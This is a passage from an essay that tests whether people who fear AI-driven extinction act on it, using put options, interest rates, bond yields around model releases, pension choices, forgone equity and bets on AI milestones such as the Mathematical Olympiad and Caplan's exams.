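| An AI disaster halves share prices within a year, and most people live on for some time | The puts pay |
| Damage from AI lowers share prices by 20% a year | The puts expire worthless |
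| War or sabotage closes the exchanges and banks | The worrier may be unable to collect |
| Investors decide that AI companies will never earn enough | The puts pay if the fall is steep, though AI has harmed nobody |

Buying puts makes sense for people who expect a sharp, visible disaster that most people survive for a while. It also makes sense for people who think AI is overrated, including those who, like Remmelt, bet on a crash in the AI market. Someone worried about AI who followed Cowen's advice would therefore show that they expect a crash, but not that they expect extinction.

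A refusal to buy puts is stronger evidence of insincerity when the person claims a higher risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that extinction by AI would be preceded by the crash to $50 in the example above, early enough for a put to pay out. Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% in a decade is roughly 1% a year, so AI would add about half a percentage point to the annual chance of a crash. On a $100,000 payout, that is worth $500, a tenth of the $5,000 premium. If puts are overpriced by more than a tenth, a person who shares Hubinger's estimate can expect to lose money on them. In 2024 Colbourn put the chance of extinction by January 2028 at slightly under 50%, or about 17% a year. By the same reasoning, AI would add about $8,500 a year to the value of his puts, well over the whole premium. Cowen's challenge is therefore a reasonable test for Colbourn, if he expects a crash first, but a weak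 one for most of the researchers who made news in September 2026.

Cowen might answer that people buy insurance even though they expect to lose money on it, because they would need the money more after a fire than before it. A payout from puts would be similarly valuable if it came in time to support a family through a depression or to pay for work on AI safety. It would be less valuable to someone who took the crash as a sign that they had a few months to live.

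Cowen also assumes that worriers manage their money according to their opinions, but Caplan had told him in 2013 that most people do not. Many people who expect a recession never buy a put. In his second August post, Cowen speculated that worriers reject more ordinary dangers, such as $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs, because a dramatic fear holds their group together. That may be true of some worriers, but inertia and the cost of puts would also keep people from buying them.

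### Interest rates as a measure of fear

Investors as a group may reveal more than any one person's portfolio. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that a widespread expectation of transformative AI, good or bad, would raise real interest rates. They started from a standard formula known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the rate at which people expect their consumption to grow, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. The rate at which they discount the future, ρ, partly reflects the chance that they won't be alive to see it.

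People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. They save less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year lifts the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Extinction risk has a smaller effect at the probabilities most researchers give. If everyone adopted Hubinger's estimate, ρ would rise by about one percentage point and the interest rate would go from 3% to 4%.

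Actual rates were low. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, after being below zero in March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not assign a high probability to either explosive growth or extinction within 30 to 50 years, and that they decisively rejected timelines of under ten years. If investors were wrong, people worried about AI could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise.

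They considered share prices a poor gauge. High share prices for chipmakers can reflect hopes of profit but cannot reveal fear of extinction. Even good news about AI has mixed effects on shares, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

There is much better evidence that expected growth affects interest rates than that extinction risk does. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a later paper by the same three economists, used growth and inflation forecasts for 89 countries and found higher real rates where forecasters expected faster growth. Its evidence on extinction risk came from studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that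 they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but nobody has measured how a shared fear of extinction affects interest rates.

A disaster with survivors should have the opposite effect. People who expect to live through a depression or a war save more to prepare for it, which pushes interest rates down. Someone who expects years of chaos before extinction therefore can't be sure which way rates will move.

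Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that the makeup of growth matters. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become, and they have no reason to stop saving. Uncertainty about growth also lowers the interest rate, because people save in case things go badly. With σ at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by two percentage points.

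An unequal boom could have a much larger effect. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model, the people who own risky assets get most of the gains from AI, while everyone else wants the safety of bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his results, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero. So rates can be low even when investors expect AI to transform the economy. In a March 2026 interview, published as Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

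These complications concern growth. In every model that Chow and colleagues reviewed, a higher risk of death raised interest rates. But investors also need a reason to trade on that risk. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that a bet on the early arrival of transformative AI ties up investors' money until it has little or no value to them, because everyone is either dead or very rich. A shrewd investor who expected this would spend more instead, and one person's spending is too small to change interest rates.

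An investor could still profit if other people became afraid in time. Suppose the 30-year real interest rate is 1.6%, and it rises to 2.6% because investors come to believe in a 1% annual risk of extinction. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. If investors never changed their minds, the bet would earn nothing, even if the fear was justified. Low interest rates could then mean that investors see no danger, or that those who do see it don't expect enough others to agree before the end. Cowen's puts also depend on other investors becoming afraid in time.

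### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. They examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured the yields, or annual returns, on ordinary US government bonds and on bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In Chow and colleagues' simple model, fearful or hopeful investors would demand higher yields after impressive releases.

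Government bond yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, which is a large move for these bonds. The drop lasted for about six weeks after a model's release. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which early access might partly explain. For example, the evaluation group METR received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

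Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates drawn from the same years. They also sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the release (17 releases) or further away (13). The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this large if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

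| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 after which forecasters expected it later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The overall result is therefore fairly fragile over the longer period, but the result for signs of faster progress is stronger. Its direction stayed the same when the researchers left out any one, two or three releases, though some omissions made it statistically insignificant. It also held with controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

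Disappointing releases did not raise yields, which is odd if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. The probability that Metaculus users gave to human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

In a simple economic model, the fall in yields has two main explanations. Each release might have lowered the consumption growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or it might have lowered the annual probability they assigned to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an economy so abundant that money no longer matters. Both would make a future payment worthless, so bond yields alone cannot distinguish fear of extinction from hope of abundance.

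If the extreme outcome were the whole explanation, the 30 releases together would have lowered investors' estimate of its annual probability by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate at least that high, which is equivalent to about a 26% chance over a decade. It is hard to believe that bond traders were that worried or hopeful in 2022 and became less so after three years of rapid progress.

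Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence against this explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction should move their prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, the ratio between the two prices rose for bonds with long maturities, which means something else must have changed as well.

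Maresca's unequal boom is one possible explanation. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save a large share of their money, so more money goes into bonds. A third is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default did not clearly fall around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

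They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. This is evidence that some people with money at stake pay attention to the technology, but it reveals little about how likely investors think extinction is. A release might have slightly raised their fear of extinction while some other effect pushed yields down by more. Because the study measures changes around release dates, it also would not detect investors who believed throughout those three years that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

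## Pensions, debt and forgone shares as evidence of belief

A person's savings should reflect that person's own expectations, whereas bond yields combine the views of millions of investors. The psychologist Paul Bloom tried to apply this test to a computer science professor who had said on stage at a festival that there was a 99% chance AI would wipe out humanity within about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor dodged the question. Bloom conceded that it was none of his business, but guessed that the professor did not want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

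Caplan expects pessimists to go into debt as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he wrote that he had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years.

### People who changed their plans

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He said on a podcast that he does not save for retirement, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). He still has a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, from his time at Google, but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. Asked whether he thought it more likely than not that humans would be gone in ten years, he said yes.

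Soares left Google in 2014, and Americans can't pay into a former employer's 401(k), so his dormant account there is weak evidence by itself. His statement that he isn't saving for retirement at all is better evidence. If that has been true for the whole decade, he made the choice long before his 2025 book with Yudkowsky brought him a wide audience, so publicity is an unlikely motive. Someone who invests $10,000 a year at a 7% return has about $138,000 after ten years, so the choice will be expensive if he is wrong.

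Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and his colleague Alain Enthoven made the same choice during the Cold War, as young analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a passage from Ellsberg's memoir in which he recalls that they turned down RAND's very generous retirement plan. Both were in their late twenties and did not believe they would live to collect. Ellsberg lived to 92. Like Camping's followers, he gave up money because of a sincere but mistaken belief about the end of the world.

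Other pessimists have changed more than how they save for retirement. Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* describes an AI safety researcher, under the name Henry, who sees a 50% chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within a few years. He has given up dating to focus on his work and donates a third of his income to AI safety groups. He also planned a shelter against engineered diseases, with a pressurized tent, air filters and three years of food, for under $10,000. 不懂经's (2026) Chinese translation of the article, in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that he has less money each year.

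Henry's choices reflect different beliefs from Soares's. A shelter is useful only if some people could survive the disaster, and a donation only if money can still help prevent it, so neither would help much if someone were 99% sure that everyone would die.

A person can also stop saving out of optimism. Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, points out that Elon Musk also told people in January not to worry about retirement, but because he expects AI to create so much wealth that savings won't matter. Nielsen mentions a report that some AI researchers have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer before they die of it. An empty pension account alone therefore doesn't show whether its owner shares Musk's reasoning or Soares's.

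### What a probability implies for saving

A 10% chance of dying before a certain date lowers the average value of $100 on that date to $90. To see what this does to saving, suppose someone divides a sum between spending now and spending after the date, and ignore interest and impatience. Let p be the chance of being dead by then, c the amount spent now and s the amount saved. Assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is spending twice as much. The best plan makes the last dollar equally valuable in both uses:

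1 ÷ c = (1 − p) ÷ s.

The share saved is therefore (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p). A person who is more afraid of poverty in old age will save more. If doubling a person's spending makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them, then s = c × √(1 − p).

| Chance of death by the date | Share saved | Share saved by someone more afraid of poverty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
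| 80% | 17% | 31% |
| 90% | 9% | 24% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

At 10%, the change is too small for an outsider to notice. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raised the question of whether to invest in a pension at those odds, and the table suggests that it is still worthwhile. However, a pension may be 30 years away, and the risk could continue after 2030. If the risk stayed at Hubinger's 10% per decade, the chance of extinction within 30 years would be 27%, and the share saved would fall from 50% to 42%. People's saving differs by more than that for many reasons, so Hubinger's pension would be almost no evidence of whether he is sincere.

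Bloom's professor should save 2% to 20% as much as someone who sees no danger, so he was the right person for Bloom to question. If the risk stayed at 50% per decade, Soares would have a one in eight chance of surviving for 30 years. He should then save 11% as much as someone who sees no danger, or 26% if he is more afraid of poverty. His old Google retirement account may already hold that much.

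Even a convinced pessimist can have a good reason to pay into a pension. Many American employers match what their staff contribute. With a full match, giving up $100 of salary puts $200 in the account. Someone who later leaves the job and withdraws the money early typically pays a 10% penalty, which leaves $180 before income tax, compared with $100 in salary. If they can keep the employer's share when they leave, contributing makes them better off, unless they expect the world to end before they can change jobs and withdraw the money. Bloom would have learned more by asking whether the professor saved anything beyond the match.

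### Planning for survival

In November 2026, the LessWrong user Annapurna started a thread titled *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two people to reply had. One of them, Ustice, argued that a person with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case their whole life is ahead of them. Another LessWrong user similarly argued that someone who believes there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight should plan for the remaining 5%, when retirement savings will be useful. That user added that the same person can consistently campaign against building machines that make universes disappear.

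This argument fully applies to choices that matter only if humanity survives, such as whether to hold shares or bonds. It applies only partly to how much to save, because money spent today is useful whether or not the world ends. With an 80% chance of death, the table gives a saving rate of 17% or 31%, compared with 50% for someone who expects to live. Ustice is right that pessimists should not spend everything, but the argument does not explain why someone who believes the chance of death is 80% would save exactly as much as before.

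One possible explanation is that AI could make savings more valuable to survivors. The other person who replied to Annapurna mentioned the fear of a "permanent underclass", people who own nothing when machines can do all the work. Ustice was trying to be more careful with money for a similar reason. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth three times as much if wages collapsed. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should then save 73% of the sum in the example, far more than someone who never thinks about AI. At an 80% chance of extinction, the share is 38%. The abundance Musk expects would have the opposite effect, because it would make an extra dollar worth almost nothing.

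A pessimist who saves heavily may fear poverty as well as death. To judge whether someone's savings fit their p(doom), an observer would also need to know what that person expects if humanity survives.

Some people fall in between and adjust a little. A 34-year-old reader of an AI newsletter wrote that he expected advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to transform society during his lifetime. He was still saving, but less than a few years earlier, and had stopped postponing things he wanted to do. This roughly matches the recommendation in the table for a moderate pessimist, but his bank account would look like an ordinary saver's.

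### Why few pessimists borrow heavily

Kokotajlo has partly met Caplan's test. He said that his family had not paid off its student loans, and that he bought a car on credit over the longest repayment period available instead of paying cash. He would have taken a $10,000 loan at low interest if offered one, but he found the subject unpleasant and had not looked into larger loans.

He may not have missed much. Bank loans that could replace a prepaid bet are rare, because most personal loans require monthly payments from the start. On a five-year loan of $50,000 at 10% interest, the borrower pays about $1,062 a month, or $63,700 in total. If AI kills everyone after exactly three years, the borrower will have repaid $38,200 and will escape the other $25,500. Someone who is certain of this expects to come out $11,800 ahead. Someone who thinks it 10% likely expects to escape only $2,550 of the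 payments, but takes on $13,700 of interest.

Credit limits also keep most people from borrowing very large sums. One participant on the Effective Altruism Forum knew of no loan that would let a person benefit substantially from predicting doom. Another suggested that AI safety groups already had more money than good uses for it, which would weaken the case for borrowing to donate.

Caplan assumes that pessimists want to spend their last years enjoying themselves, but Soares told the podcast that he does everything he can to prevent extinction, which he does not regard as inevitable. C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be doing ordinary things, such as playing tennis, when it arrived. Soares would rather they were lobbying for nonproliferation treaties. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to borrow for pleasure, whatever their p(doom).

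### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that people who fear nuclear war will save less because they expect a shorter future. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for American saving since the Second World War, and found that saving was lower when the perceived threat was higher. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to disaster. The *Bulletin* moved the clock's hands only 11 times between its first appearance in 1947 and 1984, and a measure that changes so rarely can easily line up with some other trend in the economy.

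*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) found that, among 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984, people saved less where more of them thought a world war was likely. A 10% increase in the share who thought so was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in net private saving, after adjusting for other influences.

That effect is implausibly large for a response to fear alone. Suppose a country saves 10% of its income and the share of people who expect a war rises by ten percentage points (assuming that is what "10%" means here). If those additional people have average incomes and stop saving completely, the national saving rate falls by one percentage point. To lower it by 4.1 points, they would have to spend about 31% more than they earn every year. With only 19 countries in the sample, the estimate more likely also reflects other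 differences between them.

Answers from individuals are better evidence, because they show whether the same people who fear war also save less. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. An unmeasured factor could still explain both the fear and the low saving, but the result suggests that ordinary people's stated fears of catastrophe have some connection to what they do with their money.

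There is also evidence for Bloom's suspicion from the same period. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, by the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), reviewed more than 50 studies. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third on average, and those surveyed in Chicago put it at a half. Most Americans did not expect to survive one. From these answers, Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most took no action, such as writing to politicians, joining campaigns or signing petitions.

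Fiske compared them to a friend who had cancer and the same one in three chance of dying, and who went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial, but nobody would conclude from her routine that she didn't believe her doctors. Fiske also noted that most people rarely take part in politics beyond voting, and that there was no sign they thought their actions would make a difference. This explains why someone might believe in the danger without campaigning against it. It explains less about pensions, because saving less doesn't depend on changing anyone else's mind.

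People who have received a fatal diagnosis are closer to the position of Bloom's professor. Research on their finances finds that, apart from higher medical bills, their spending changes surprisingly little, though they give somewhat more away and draw down some of their savings. If they behave like this, the professor could believe his 99% estimate and still keep paying into his pension.

The comparison is limited because a dying person may be too ill to enjoy spending, may need money for treatment, and can leave the rest to family. Someone who expects human extinction has more reason to spend, since they have no heirs to save for and may be healthy until the last day. Young people who learn that their lives will be short also make larger adjustments, as the Huntington's carriers who did not finish college did. Spending habits may be harder to change than future plans.

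### Shares given up and shares kept

Jacob Coxon gave up equity, a more visible sacrifice than a pension. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, so he left with none. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation, though he still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. Mills noted that researchers who had resigned over safety at other companies, particularly Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

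This is better evidence against Seymour's charge of salesmanship than a bet would be. Anthropic was about to go public, so even a small holding might have been worth a great deal, and Coxon could have had some shares by waiting two months. But his decision is weak evidence of his p(doom). Someone certain that the world would end in 2030 could have stayed, sold the shares after the listing and spent or donated the money years before then. Coxon evidently cared more about leaving and speaking out than about the money, but a person could feel the same whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 50%.

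Coxon might also have wanted attention, or disliked the job. He may have been looking for approval from well-known pessimists, but at least one of them, Soares, did not encourage him to quit. When Coxon contacted him a day or two before resigning, Soares suggested that he consider organizing his colleagues instead. Soares later said he was glad that Coxon ignored the advice.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. In a less publicized case, a forum member reported taking a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on AI risk, and also increasing their own spending.

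Many safety researchers stay at the companies and keep their shares. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said the company had no plan yet, and Hubinger is still at Anthropic. Critics can ask why people who think their employer may help to kill everyone would accept part of its profits. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also sees a 90% chance that extinction won't make the shares worthless, so keeping them is consistent with that estimate. A researcher may also believe that a safety team inside the company reduces the danger. Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares whenever they like, so holding them may not be a choice.

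The shares create a different problem because they give their owner a financial interest in what the public believes. If warnings attract investors, as Seymour argued, an employee who owns shares profits from sounding alarmed, but loses money if warnings lead to strict regulation. Until someone knows which effect is larger, the shares can't count for or against a warning. Coxon left without the shares, which removed most of this doubt about him.

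### Compared with a wager

These choices usually cost far more than the bets pessimists have made. Soares may have gone without a six-figure pension, and Coxon without valuable shares, whereas Yudkowsky's premium over a bank loan was $54. Cowen had recommended judging people by large decisions like these. But an observer can calculate from a bet's written terms how likely the bettor must think the outcome is for the bet to be worthwhile. Nobody tested what terms would have persuaded Soares to save for a pension, and he might have stopped saving for other reasons, such as a modest salary or a dislike of financial planning.

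The public also hears about a very unusual group of pessimists, because journalists look for people who build shelters or empty their retirement accounts rather than those with ordinary pensions. Caplan, by contrast, hears of too few cases, since people have little reason to tell him about their debts. Neither the articles nor Caplan's experience can show how many pessimists have changed their finances. A survey could ask AI researchers what their p(doom) is, what they expect if humanity survives and how much they save, much as Russett and Slemrod did with nuclear war.

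Advocates also have reason to live conventionally because eccentric behavior makes them less persuasive. Suppose a campaigner asks a government minister for stricter rules on AI, and the minister asks about her pension. If she has one, the minister may conclude that she doesn't believe her own warnings. If she has cashed it in to buy tinned food and an air filter, the minister may decide that she has poor judgment. Her best course may be to keep the pension and explain the arithmetic. Bloom's professor could have tried that too, but his case would have been harder to make at 99%.

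## Bets on what AI will be able to do

People who disagree about extinction can bet on AI milestones that should come first. An AI able to kill everyone would need abilities that no system had in 2021, and observers can watch for those abilities while everyone is alive. Betting on such a milestone is a proxy bet, a bet on an observable event that stands in for an outcome nobody could settle a bet on. The winner can spend the money, so the odds imply probabilities in the ordinary way. It is hard to find a milestone that is relevant to the disagreement and to which the two sides assign different probabilities.

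### A gold medal in mathematics

In November 2021, Yudkowsky looked for such a milestone with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Both took the danger from AI seriously, but Christiano expected years of visible economic change before AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, while Yudkowsky expected much less warning.

The disagreement produced hardly any bets, though one that large ought to have produced plenty. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect that to happen before AI became dangerous either. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but on the terms he suggested, Yudkowsky could have collected only when the end of the world already looked close. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky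 considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems. Christiano (2022) set out their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem.

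Neither man staked money, though they easily could have. If Yudkowsky had put up $12 against Christiano's $88, each would have gained $4 on average by his own estimate. Christiano proposed that they stake their credibility instead, and worked out how much the result should change it.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records a score of 35 out of 42 for Google's Gemini Deep Think. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. The models solved five problems but missed the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition, so his more confident forecast held up that year.

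Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. An observer should multiply the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide by the ratio of the two forecasts:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 ÷ 0.08).

Someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better guide, while someone who trusted Christiano three times as much should still favor him, by 60% to 40%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84 in Christiano's favor, which would have raised an equally trusting person's confidence in him only from 50% to 52%. Christiano put this as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky won the bet and an eighth of a bit for himself if Christiano won, where a bit is a doubling of the odds.

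Even one bit of evidence, which would double the odds, may be too much. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on the question, and Christiano had never worked on getting machines to prove theorems. One commenter would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that a very small update would be reasonable. Yudkowsky did not expect the result either. His 16% was higher than Christiano's estimate, but it still made failure more than five times as likely as success, and a commenter who wrote down 30% deserves more credit than he does.

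Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to abilities far beyond human ones, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. These forecasts are more useful to an observer than the wager itself, because they connect a school mathematics contest to the dispute about danger, and Christiano made them more than three years before he knew the result.

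### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, thought the claim was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive soon. They bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the deadline. The table lists the milestones and the comments Barnett made on them once he expected to lose.

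| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A single model trained with 10^30 operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little ingenuity |
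| More than 80% on the hardest tasks in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes at nearly human speed | Probably a sound prediction |
| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in their lives, and the technology was already quite good |

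Takers could bet at even odds that AI would reach at least two milestones by January 1, 2026, which suited people who thought this more than 50% likely. If they chose the January 1, 2030 deadline instead, they had to stake three dollars against one, which raised the threshold to 75%.

Several readers pointed out that these terms did not contradict the post. Someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance, think it 60% likely that two of the milestones would be reached by 2030, and rightly refuse to risk $3 to win $1. Others thought that anyone offering even money on a list like this must have short timelines too. Barnett denied having short timelines, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on tests and reshaping the economy. He expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at three to one in his favor, he needed only a better than 25% chance of winning to come out ahead on average.

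The 2030 terms also offered a poor return. A taker certain of winning would have tied up $1,500 for nearly eight years to gain $500, or about 3.8% a year. Barnett and Besiroglu had anticipated this and were willing to use a series of two-year contracts. Another objection was that the list contained the wrong abilities. The post's author, who by then had retracted it, said the danger would come from AI that was extremely good at writing software, which might still be unable to drive a car or handle dishes.

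Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. When someone suggested that he ask for the money in advance, as Yudkowsky had with Caplan, Helm-Burger replied that the details didn't worry him. He wanted people to see that he took his beliefs seriously. He was betting on frightening progress by 2030, not on the end of the world, so he could win and still be alive to collect.

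Barnett lost confidence after a few months. When Google announced a large improvement on MATH that summer, he downloaded the problems for the first time and found many simple. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the test and on a previous best score of 6.9%, which turned out to come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He now put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He insisted that he had learned more about the test than about AI. A commenter answered that if older models had been more capable than anyone had noticed, Barnett should still expect AGI sooner.

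Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, although the terms allowed them to wait. Barnett didn't think he had strictly lost yet, but he considered a win on a technicality uninteresting. The early concessions partly address a reader's complaint that a bet on short timelines teaches people nothing until it is dangerously late. Barnett changed his forecast years before the deadline because he had to keep checking the evidence. AI later passed the mathematics and programming tests, while the conditions requiring a dishwashing robot and a faultless Tesla went unmet for longer.

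One participant was surprised that so few people had accepted such generous terms, since dozens or perhaps hundreds of forum members with short timelines must have seen them. He wondered whether this showed a difference between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett had made the offer to test for such a difference, but he doubted that it explained the low response. He thought few readers had realized how weak the tests were, because finding out meant digging into the details, which he had not done himself.

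His explanation is more convincing. At least one more reader had volunteered for the 2030 bet, on condition that a deliberate slowdown by the major labs would cancel it, but nobody finalized the agreement. The people who stayed out also passed up a bet that their side won easily, so they can't have declined because it was bad for them. Some of them may not have believed what they said about short timelines, but more probably a few hundred dollars in 2026 wasn't enough to make them study seven sets of rules. Sumner gave much the same reason for not betting on Trump.

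### Caplan's exams

Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 labor economics course, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, published in January 2023, he explained why he did not expect much better. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their hype, and he thought the enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. A reader objected that anyone who applies this rule will be right 95% of the time but miss every invention that matters.

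Barnett took the other side at even odds, with each staking $500. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may attempt each exam once. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan will grade the answers on the same scale as his students' work, and Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or grade is unfair. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, so in this bet the person who expected rapid progress prepaid the skeptic.

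In March 2023, a reader ran the same labor economics exam through GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth in the class. An A required 60. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that relying on base rates had failed him. He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Barnett had also graded GPT-4 on the exam. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he gave it an A by a modest margin but wasn't yet sure that it could win him the bet.

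Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on his blog post about the exam, though knowledgeable friends assured him that it hadn't. He tried again with an exam for a course he had never taught before, so there was no earlier version for a model to learn from. GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. "This is the real deal," Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, and compared himself to doubting Thomas.

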